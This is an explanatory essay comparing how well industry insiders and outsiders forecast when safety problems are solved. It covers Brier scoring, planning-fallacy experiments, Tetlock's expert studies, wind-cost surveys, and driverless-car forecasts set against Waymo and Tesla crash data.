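# Insiders and Outsiders as Forecasters of When Safety Problems Get Solved

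## Who counts as an insider, what counts as solved, and how forecasts are scored

People who build a technology often publicly predict when they will solve its hardest safety problems. People outside the industry often predict a later date, and some say the problems will never be solved. Regulators make plans and investors commit money based on these forecasts, so it matters which group has been right more often.

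Two people who knew the subject well gave dates for fully driverless cars that were almost sixty years apart. In December 2015 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", on any road and in any condition, as Korosec reported in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015). Six months later Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* that cars able to drive in every situation "will not be here until 2075".

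### Insiders, outsiders and domain experts

An insider works on the technology being forecast and has money, a career or a reputation that depends on its success. An outsider makes forecasts about it without that stake, and may be a generalist forecaster, an academic in another field or a member of the public. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the subject but need not be an insider.

Musk is an insider by any definition. Shladover, a domain expert, is harder to classify. He helped found a Berkeley research programme that tested prototype automated buses and trucks, so he had built his career on vehicle automation. But he had no company whose value depended on a car that could drive anywhere by a given year.

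Most real forecasters sit somewhere along this scale, and it helps to ask what each of them has a stake in. An engineer at the firm has a salary, and perhaps shares, that depend on the product, yet may still be franker than the boss. Wilkins reports in *Full Self Defeating* that nearly ten years after Musk's forecast, the head of Tesla's Autopilot and AI software told an interviewer, "We are lagging by maybe a couple of years". A rival's engineer gains if driverless cars succeed at all and loses nothing if Tesla's date turns out wrong. Ali Kani, who runs the automotive team at the chipmaker Nvidia, is roughly in that position, and Euronews (2026) quoted him on the obstacles to Musk's latest time frame of five to ten years. An academic needs the field to keep attracting grants, but doesn't need it to meet any one company's deadline.

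Founders and managers who have left are hard to classify. They keep their knowledge and no longer draw a salary, but they may have kept shares, started a competitor or left on bad terms. Electrek's *Two former Tesla self-driving leaders are telling a different story* (2025) describes how two former leaders of Tesla's self-driving programme gave an account very different from Musk's in October 2025. Their account is more interesting because they left, but leaving doesn't make them outsiders.

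The line between insiders and outsiders is blurred in other fields too. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found it hard to separate the people who produce the models from those who use them, and found that producers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting a model's shortcomings. Working closely on something therefore doesn't guarantee seeing its faults, and we can learn little about insiders from a study of "experts" unless it reports who employed them.

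### What "solved" can mean

The weakest meaning of "solved" is that somebody has shown a solution working once. Korosec's article gives an example. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month and offered Musk a bet that a car using his system could keep its lane for the length of Interstate 405. Musk declined. He suspected that Hotz could manage one stretch of road but doubted that the system would work on roads everywhere.

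A stronger meaning of "solved" is that the system is safer than a stated benchmark. Musk used this standard when he defined full autonomy as having a lower chance of an accident than a person. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, now publishes such comparisons. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The size of the gain depends on which crashes and drivers are compared. An independent study by an insurance-industry safety institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo treats "safer than the average driver"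 and "safe enough" as separate claims, and uses another process to decide the second before it releases new software.

The third meaning is acceptance, either through a regulator's approval or through wide use. Musk allowed regulators an extra year after the technology was ready, and five years or more in some jurisdictions. General use could take even longer. In a 2025 report cited by Euronews, the World Economic Forum predicted that the world would not be fully driverless before the mid-2030s, and that adoption would be patchy even then. A critic could therefore test the forecast in Musk's single interview against the end of 2017, the end of 2018 or some point in the 2020s, depending on the meaning chosen.

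Technical labels don't remove the ambiguity. Musk used "level 4" from the American road-safety regulator's scale of the time, where it was the highest level and meant that the car handled an entire trip. Shladover used SAE International's engineering scale, where level four means driving without human backup in strictly defined settings and level five means driving everywhere. He expected level four within a decade. Treating Musk's level 4 and Shladover's level four as the same event would make their disagreement look like about eight years instead of almost sixty.

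A forecast needs a safety milestone, meaning a dated, checkable event showing that a specified hazard has fallen below a specified level. "Fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of Phoenix by June 2026" would qualify, but "Self-driving solved" would not because it has no date, hazard or level.

### Why a safety claim takes longer to settle

One good run is strong evidence for a performance claim, which is that a system can do something. To claim that a system is safe is to claim that something bad will hardly ever happen, wherever people use it.

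Rarity is expensive to prove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than the human one, testers need enough miles that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

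n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and that figure assumes no deaths. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars take longer to test because deaths are less frequent.

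Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to test the injury rate. This is why Waymo can report firm results on injuries and still say that it has too few miles to test fatalities separately.

The other difficulty is the range of settings. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts add that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads and that much of the data comes from the company. Kani worried about the "long tail" of situations that a system has never encountered. In 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, Waymo's cars got stuck at the dark junctions, and the service stopped for hours. The outage doesn't show that the cars can't drive, but it is evidence against a claim that they can handle any situation in a city. Past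 successes, however many, can't rule out a failure in a new situation.

### Forecasts, goals, promises and slogans

A forecast is a date that someone expects. A goal is a date that someone is working towards, and a manager can sincerely set a goal they think they have a one-in-five chance of meeting. A promise to investors is a date that people may rely on when buying shares, and a slogan contains nothing that anyone could check.

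Tesla's court cases show that the same statements can be classed as more than one of these. When customers sued over the company's driver-assistance package, its lawyers replied that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla says its self-driving technology may be a ‘failure’ — but not fraud* (2022). Shareholders then sued too, and Fortune (2023) noted that Musk had repeatedly argued that the technology underpins Tesla's share price. A judge dismissed the shareholders' case in September 2024, Graf (2024) reported in *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk’s Autopilot Marketing*. The judge classed many of Musk's claims as "corporate puffery", or exaggeration, and others as "forward-looking statements", according to The Verge's *Tesla wins again as lawsuit challenging Autopilot claims is dismissed*.

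A court decides liability, which is a separate question from accuracy. For scoring, a statement should be classified as a forecast or a goal by its original wording, before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, any missed forecast can be relabeled as a goal. Musk's 2015 wording was "I think we will have", so it was a forecast. The same rule should apply when AI companies set goals with target dates for alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend).

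Outsiders' dates can be partly rhetorical too. Shladover used to say that level five would not become feasible until after 2040. He found people quoting him as predicting 2040 and switched to 2075, apparently at least in part to guard against misquotation. He still stood by the new date, writing that level five could happen sooner, "But not by much."

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 method for checking weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

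*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives scores for two groups of people on the same set of questions, using each group's median forecast on each question. The median forecasts of superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, scored about 0.11, and those of the public scored about 0.145. A gap of a few hundredths can therefore separate very good forecasters from ordinary ones.

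*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) explains that the score mixes two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can be better at one than the other, as an invented example shows. In 2020, Ana and Ben both estimate, for each of five safety milestones, the chance that it will be reached by the end of 2030 and the year they expect it to be reached.

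| Milestone | Position at end of 2030 | Ana's chance | Ana's year | Ben's chance | Ben's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reached in 2025 | 40% | 2032 | 95% | 2024 |
| B | Reached in 2027 | 40% | 2032 | 90% | 2025 |
| C | Not reached | 40% | 2032 | 80% | 2026 |
| D | Not reached | 40% | 2032 | 70% | 2028 |
| E | Not reached | 40% | 2032 | 60% | 2029 |

Ana gave every milestone a 40% chance and two of the five arrived, so her calibration is perfect, though five events are far too few to prove much. Her forecasts show no discrimination because they were all the same. Ben ranked the milestones perfectly, but his probabilities average 79%, well above the 40% that arrived. Ana's Brier score of 0.24 is better than Ben's 0.30, and Ben would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

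Yet Ben may be the more useful person to ask. Subtracting 40 percentage points from each of his answers lowers his score to about 0.15, which is much better than Ana's. A reader who knew his habit from earlier forecasts could make that correction in advance. No similar correction could produce a ranking from Ana's answers.

Many public forecasts give only a year, with no probability. For those the simplest measure is bias in years, the average gap between the forecast date and the actual one, with early and late errors cancelling. On the two milestones that arrived, Ben was 1.5 years early on average and Ana 6 years late. Ben seems much the better forecaster, but only because the three milestones he got badly wrong have dropped out. Suppose those three finally arrive in 2035. Ben's average becomes 5 years early, and Ana's about half a year late. (Her individual misses are still large, at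 about four years each.)

Milestones that nobody has reached must therefore stay in the count, because leaving them out makes forecasters who give early dates look more accurate than they are. If the date is still unknown, the scorer can enter it as "later than today", which means that at the end of 2030, Ben's forecasts are at least 2.6 years early on average.

The opposite mistake is to count only forecasts whose dates have passed. Musk's two-year forecast expired in December 2017, and at the end of 2022 no Tesla on the road could drive itself fully, as the Los Angeles Times noted. Shladover's forecast of 2075 can't be confirmed for another half-century, and only an early success could refute it sooner. A tally of expired forecasts would therefore include many short ones that failed and leave out the long ones. To avoid both mistakes, a scorer can fix a list of milestones and a cut-off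 year in advance, then ask everyone for the probability of reaching each milestone by that year.

Everyone also has to answer the same questions for their scores to be comparable, because the Brier score depends on how often the events happen. Assel and colleagues show this with a disease that affects one patient in five. Declaring every patient healthy scores 0.20, while a test that catches 95% of cases but raises many false alarms can score 0.41, which is worse. Similarly, if only one in ten safety milestones arrives on time, a forecaster who always answers 0% scores 0.10, about as good as the superforecasters, without knowing anything about the technology.

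The date of a forecast also matters, because later forecasters know more and the same person can change their mind quickly. Musk said five or six years, and fifteen months later he said two.

Data in which insiders and outsiders answer the same questions on the same date are rare. Drug development has a survey of clinical investigators whose stated probabilities can be compared with trial results, and machine learning has a few forecasting contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls for tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away that would track machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately. Even asking people the same question may not produce forecasts that can be scored. When the Wall Street Journal asked a panel of experts whether and when cars would reach level five autonomy, three answered without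 giving a year. One said it would take human-level AI, another that promising full autonomy by a given time breeds unrealistic expectations, and a third that it might never be possible or was at least many years or decades away.

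## Three answers and the best case for each

There are few direct comparisons of insiders' and outsiders' forecasts, so people who argue about which group to believe rely on evidence from related fields. They cite surveys of wind-power specialists, experiments on students with work due, and a study of political experts that ran for almost twenty years. Some conclude that insiders deserve the most trust, and some that outsiders do. Others think that how forecasters arrived at a date matters more than who they are.

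### Trust the people doing the work

The case for insiders starts with information that outsiders lack. A company's engineers know about last week's failed test, which may never be published. They also know which problem is blocking progress on the others. An outsider who counts ten unsolved problems may expect ten years of work, even when solving one would resolve the other nine. Because trend lines are based on published results, people in the laboratory can also know about a breakthrough long before it affects the trend.

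Wind power offers a well-documented test. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 specialists about the future cost of a unit of electricity from wind, counting everything from building the turbines to paying the investors. Each specialist gave a middle estimate and a low one, which they thought costs had a 10% chance of falling below. The typical middle estimate was that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm.

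The specialists weren't hopeful enough, although the researchers had worried about wishful thinking because people who work in wind power have reasons to be hopeful about it. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared the forecasts with what happened over the next five years. Each actual figure is a range because published estimates differ.

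| Type of wind farm | Cut expected by 2030, "leading experts" | Cut expected by 2030, other specialists | Actual cut, 2014 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore | 27% | 24% | 28–36% |
| Offshore, fixed to the seabed | 35% | 29% | 28–49% (all offshore) |
| Offshore, floating | 38% | 15% | Too few farms to measure |

Onshore costs fell further in five years than the typical specialist had expected them to fall in sixteen, and further than even the low estimates for 2019. Cheap loans and cheap steel explain only a little of the difference.

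Specialists may still be worth trusting after a miss of that size, because the obvious alternative, extending the past cost trend, would have been about as wrong. Energy analysts often do this with a learning curve, which assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the world's total installed capacity doubles. For onshore wind, that percentage had long been between 10% and 20%, but from 2014 to 2019 it was between 35% and 46%. At 15%, one doubling lowers a cost of $100 to $85, and at 40% it lowers it to $60.

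For offshore wind, the specialists predicted costs better than extrapolating the trend would have. Some studies had found large cost increases between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolation would have predicted further increases. The specialists expected costs to start falling, and they did, though much faster than expected. The specialists also correctly identified bigger turbines as the main reason power would get cheaper, but they underestimated how quickly turbines would grow. They expected the typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030, and by 2019 it had already reached 7.

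Knowledge seems to have helped within the group too. Before the survey, the researchers had identified a smaller group of "leading experts", who expected bigger cost cuts than everyone else and whose offshore forecasts proved more accurate. Onshore, people who knew whole wind-power systems rather than single components forecast better, as did people who knew several regions of the world. The more accurate specialists also expressed more uncertainty, leaving a wider gap between their middle and low estimates.

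However, when costs fall faster than almost anyone expects, the most optimistic people are bound to score well, so we can't tell from one five-year stretch whether the leading experts knew more or were just more hopeful. Wiser and colleagues also found no statistical relationship between accuracy and the type of organisation a specialist worked for, so a commercial stake doesn't seem to have helped or hurt. They had no comparison group of generalist forecasters. And the cost of electricity is a measure of performance that the industry can check on every new wind farm, without waiting for a rare accident.

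### Trust the people with nothing at stake

The case for outsiders starts with the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner than similar projects have finished. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. People know that most of their past projects ran late, yet they still believe the next one will finish on time. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to complete it early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

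According to this view, insiders forecast badly because they know the plan. They imagine the work step by step and leave out the problems that nobody has thought of yet. An outsider who doesn't know the steps has to rely on how long similar work usually takes. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider for this estimate and accepting it even though it will sound "hideously long".

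Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on students. They first telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing their honours theses. On average the students expected to need 33.9 more days, and they took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so they understate the delay.

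The researchers then compared people's forecasts for themselves with other people's forecasts for them. Forty-one students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Three observers per student (123 in all) predicted when that student would finish. Every observer saw the deadline and the student's own forecast. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw when the student usually finished such work, and some saw both.

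The students expected to take 5.5 days on average but took 6.8, so their forecasts were 1.3 days too early. The observers expected 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too late. Only one of the 41 students mentioned past experience when explaining a forecast, but almost half of the observers mentioned the student's record. The observers did what the theory predicts and avoided the early bias, but they were no more accurate. The average error in either direction was 1.8 days for the students and 2.7 for the observers, a difference that could be due to chance. A regulator might still prefer the observers, because relying on a safety date that is too early can do more harm than relying on one that is too late.

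Later researchers found the same early bias in personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a study of one possible remedy.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock questioned something more basic, which is whether knowing a subject helps people to predict it at all. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he recruited about 280 people who forecast political and economic events as part of their work, and over almost twenty years he collected some 28,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe the project. (Journal of Accountancy gives a total of 82,361, presumably because each prediction had three parts.)

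Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes. For example, economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among the three. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. His baseline was a forecaster who knew nothing and gave each outcome a one-third chance, like a chimpanzee throwing darts.

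The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. According to LeCompte's review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts also did about as well as "dilettantes", professionals forecasting outside their own subject. Both groups beat undergraduates. Experts overestimated the chance of change by more than dilettantes did, and if specialists in technology do the same, they will predict too many breakthroughs. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge beyond roughly that of an attentive newspaper reader adds little to political forecasts.

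A forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency began in 2011 seemed to strengthen the case. Near the tournament's end, Steven Rieber of the agency said that "subject matter expertise doesn't matter as much as you might think", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fortune telling* (2015). People often repeat a claim that the tournament's best amateurs beat CIA analysts by 30%.

That claim has since weakened. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but little evidence that they beat domain experts. A later review, Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, concluded that top forecasters seem only slightly better than domain experts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, acknowledged in *Comparing Superforecasting and the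 Intelligence Community* that it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did give superforecasters and domain experts the same questions.

Neither Buehler's experiments nor Tetlock's study tested insiders forecasting a new technology. Buehler's students had a stake in their work, but the work was routine. The observers were also students and probably knew nearly as much about such assignments. Tetlock's experts had knowledge, but they were anonymous and mostly predicted events outside their control. He compared domain experts with other educated professionals, not insiders with outsiders. Neither study included forecasts of when a hazard would fall below some level.

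The economist Bryan Caplan also objected, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), that Tetlock had chosen questions that experts disagree about and left out the ones their fields had settled. The experts would have looked better on a test of settled knowledge. But this objection doesn't help insiders much when they predict when a safety problem will be solved, because the answer is never settled in advance.

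### Ask how they arrived at the date

The third group thinks the forecasting method matters more than whether the forecaster is an insider or an outsider. Either one can forecast by imagining how the plan will unfold or by checking how long the last five projects took. Statisticians can also combine many people's forecasts without deciding whom to trust. *Demand Forecasting* (2012), a guide to forecasting methods, recommends combining forecasts from different people and different methods.

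Combining insiders' and outsiders' forecasts works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a safety milestone arrives in 2034, after three insiders forecast 2027, 2030 and 2033 and three outsiders forecast 2033, 2037 and 2041. The six forecasts miss by 3.8 years on average, but their average, 2033.5, misses by only half a year.

There is an exact rule for how much averaging helps:

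(error of the average)² = average of the squared errors − variance of the forecasts

The variance measures how much the forecasters disagree, as the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. In the example, subtracting the variance of 20.58 from the average squared error of 20.83 leaves 0.25. The square root of that is the error of the group's average, half a year. For the same average squared error, a group that disagrees more will have a more accurate average.

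Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. The three insiders were all early, so their errors didn't cancel out. Their average forecast, 2030, is four years early, which is also the average size of their individual errors. If the outsiders had taken their dates from the insiders' press releases and said 2028, 2031 and 2034, the average of all six would still be 3.5 years early. Adding a few people with different sources of information can therefore help more than adding many who think alike.

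Buehler and colleagues' figures show the same effect. The students' forecasts were 1.3 days too early on average and the observers' were 1.7 days too late, so averaging the two would have left a bias of only 0.2 days. The combined forecast could still have been far off for individual students.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked which old technology forecasts came true and compared accuracy with nine attributes of each forecast. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Forecasts in government documents succeeded about as often as others, although scoring them took more interpretation.

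A related 2012 report for the US Defense Department also found that trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Carie Mullins wrote the 2012 report and also worked on the 2013 study, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Some long-range forecasts have done well. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored 1990s predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did worse with their 1967 list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half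 of those forecasts good and timely. The results varied widely between fields, so the subject of a forecast may matter as well as how far ahead it is made.

Trend methods failed for wind power when the trend changed, and they need a quantity that somebody has measured for years. Injury crashes per mile could be that quantity for driverless cars, but there is no trend to extend for a kind of accident that has never happened.

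The way people think also counts as a method. Qualifications and politics mattered little to how well Tetlock's experts forecast, but their style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock wrote in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, that "what experts think matters far less than how they think". "Foxes", who draw on many sources and are comfortable saying "maybe", forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything and often call things certain or impossible. Tetlock borrowed both labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

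Foxes also changed their minds more when events proved them wrong. They moved 59% of the distance that the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs moved 19%. If a missed deadline should cut someone's confidence in a technology from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

Some of these habits can be taught. In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the intelligence tournament, the best forecasters were more open-minded, had training in probability, worked with colleagues and updated their forecasts more often. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a statistical model that used such factors to predict forecasters' Brier scores. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual scores, so it accounted for about 40% of the variance.

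Insiders don't all see the same thing, which is another reason not to rely on the labels. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the people who built, managed and criticised the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles. His 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy* describes how their doubts about the missiles' accuracy varied with their distance from the work. The people who produced the measurements had doubts because they knew the assumptions behind each number. Programme managers and other committed users, who received the numbers without that background, were the most confident. Critics and supporters of rival weapons were the least confident. MacKenzie called the low uncertainty in the middle group the "certainty trough".

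The people who announce a company's dates are usually executives, so they may well be in the trough while their own engineers are not. A reader who wants an insider's opinion should therefore look for one from somebody who runs the tests. The wind survey shows a hint of the pattern, since equipment manufacturers were more cautious than other specialists about near-term progress. But MacKenzie was describing confidence, not accuracy, and wind costs then fell much faster than the cautious respondents expected. The pattern isn't universal either, since Lahsen's climate modellers sometimes missed faults that users could see.

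### Where the three answers disagree

Much of the disagreement is over whether insiders' dates are too early. Buehler's students expected to finish their own work sooner than they did, while the wind specialists expected costs across a whole industry to fall later than they did. People may be too hopeful about their own deadlines without being too hopeful about their field. If so, a company's date for its own product is less trustworthy than the same engineers' answers to a survey about the industry. The dates that reach the public may also lean early if bold forecasts get more attention.

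Insiders could predict dates that are too early and still be good at ranking problems by which will be solved first. The thesis students' forecasts were too early, but the correlation between their predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. In the assignment experiment, the students and the observers ranked about equally well, with correlations of 0.60 for the students and between 0.51 and 0.64 for the three groups of observers. But every observer had seen the student's own forecast and followed it closely, so some of the observers' skill at ranking may have come from the students. Tetlock's results are evidence against an insider advantage, since his experts did no better in their own subjects than outside them. If insiders do rank better, it would make sense to ask them about the order of events and ask somebody else about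 the dates.

Safety may also be harder to forecast than performance, because the worst failures are so rare that an insider probably hasn't seen one in private tests either. That would shrink the insider's advantage on the questions that matter most for safety. Defenders of insiders can reply that engineers see near misses that outsiders rarely hear about. None of the studies described above can settle this, because none scored forecasts of a safety milestone.

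The last disagreement is about whether a known bias can be corrected. Asking forecasters to correct themselves has had mixed results. In one of Buehler's experiments, students recalled that they usually finished only a day before the deadline, but their forecasts were still too optimistic. Another group had to work out how their past experience applied to the new assignment. This removed their bias toward early dates, but their forecasts were no more accurate, because they were now as likely to be too late as too early.

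A reader can make the correction instead, as with the invented forecaster Ben, whose probabilities were all too high. The thesis students finished 21.6 days late on average, so adding 21.6 days to every forecast would have removed the bias. Most of the error would have remained, because some students were much later than others. The published statistics imply that their delays had a standard deviation of about 36 days, so the typical miss, measured as the square root of the average squared error, would have fallen only from about 42 days to about 36.

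The reader would also have to know the 21.6 days in advance, which is possible when a forecaster has a long record of similar forecasts. For a new technology, someone has to choose which older projects to learn from (reference-class forecasting), and reasonable people can choose different ones.

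## Driverless cars: when would they be safe without a driver?

Insiders and outsiders both publicly predicted dates for driverless cars, and enough of those dates have passed to compare their forecasts. The extremes were Musk's forecast of two years and Shladover's of 2075. Carmakers, technology companies, academics and journalists made dozens of forecasts between the two.

### What company leaders promised

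The table below lists eleven statements from 2012 to 2019. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, spoke at the signing of California's driverless-car law. Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's car project, spoke at a TED conference, and John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, at a technology conference in Lisbon. Ford issued a press release. Fortune (2017) reported Musk's 2017 forecast and the claim by Kyle Vogt, who ran General Motors' driverless-car company, Cruise. By 2019 Urmson had left Google and founded a rival, Aurora. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* relays what he told the magazine Slate that June.

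| Date | Who | Wording | Milestone and due date | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Brin, Google | "count on one hand the number of years" | Ordinary people can ride, by 2017 | Forecast | Public rides began in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2013 | Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | "committing to be ready" | Automated cars on the market, by 2020 | Goal | Missed |
| March 2015 | Urmson, Google | "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | His son, 11, won't need a driving licence, by late 2019 | Goal | Missed |
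| December 2015 | Musk, Tesla | "approximately two years" | Full autonomy on any road, by end of 2017 | Forecast | Not reached by late 2026 |
| August 2016 | Ford | "in commercial operation in 2021" | Driverless ride-hailing cars | Goal | Ford shut down the venture in 2022 |
| September 2017 | Musk, Tesla | "two years away" | "Sleeping in our cars", by 2019 | Forecast | Not reached in cars people own |
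| September 2017 | Vogt, GM | "designed to operate without a driver" | A car for mass production, no date for driverless use | Slogan | First driverless ride in late 2021; GM closed Cruise in 2024 |
| November 2017 | Krafcik, Waymo | "Fully self-driving cars are here" | Public rides within months | Forecast | Driverless public rides began in 2020 |
| April 2019 | Musk, Tesla | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Forecast | None by then, or a year later |
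| June 2019 | Urmson, Aurora | Five to ten years | Robot cars in a handful of cities, 2024–2029 | Forecast | Waymo was in four cities by the end of 2024 |
| June 2019 | Urmson, Aurora | 30 to 50 years | Everywhere, 2049–2069 | Forecast | Open |

All eight statements whose deadlines have passed were too early. Three were goals rather than forecasts. Of the five missed forecasts, three were Musk's. The only forecast that came true was Urmson's 2019 one about cities, which he made four years after the statement about his son.

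People remember bold claims that failed, so a list like this is biased against insiders. Surveys at vehicle-automation conferences also reach people who never speak on stage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a broader collection of public forecasts in 2017, copying industry leaders' dates from a website that tracked them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) lists 23 forecasts, 17 of which had come due. None of the 17 had come true, including Audi's promise of full autonomy by 2017. Four years later his list had 20 forecasts, 18 of them due, and he scored all 18 as misses. His standard is strict, but the pattern of missed forecasts doesn't depend on Musk alone.

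Some insiders corrected themselves. According to Scientific American, by 2018 the heads of Waymo, General Motors, Ford and Aurora were beginning to say that the cars would arrive gradually, starting in small areas under limited conditions. Musk made his prediction of a million robotaxis in 2019.

### How safe the cars were by late 2026

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles is strong evidence about safety on city streets. The strength of that evidence depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo builds from state police records and estimates of miles driven. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

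Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for them. The adjusted rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. Almost all of the difference comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56.

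Waymo's researchers did this analysis themselves, although journals have reviewed the method, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did the independent check. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers went through companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

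The institute found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small. These figures cover all reportable crashes, including those without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the overall reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

An empty car has nobody in it to hurt, which could make the injury figures look better. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the company's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo responds with data on airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat. Its cars are in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

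Tesla has much less evidence of safety. It started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the cars there appeared to be running without that employee. In July, Tesla's head of AI had claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and none 29% of the time. So even if "notable" covers every injury, the record is too short to show that the cars are safer than people.

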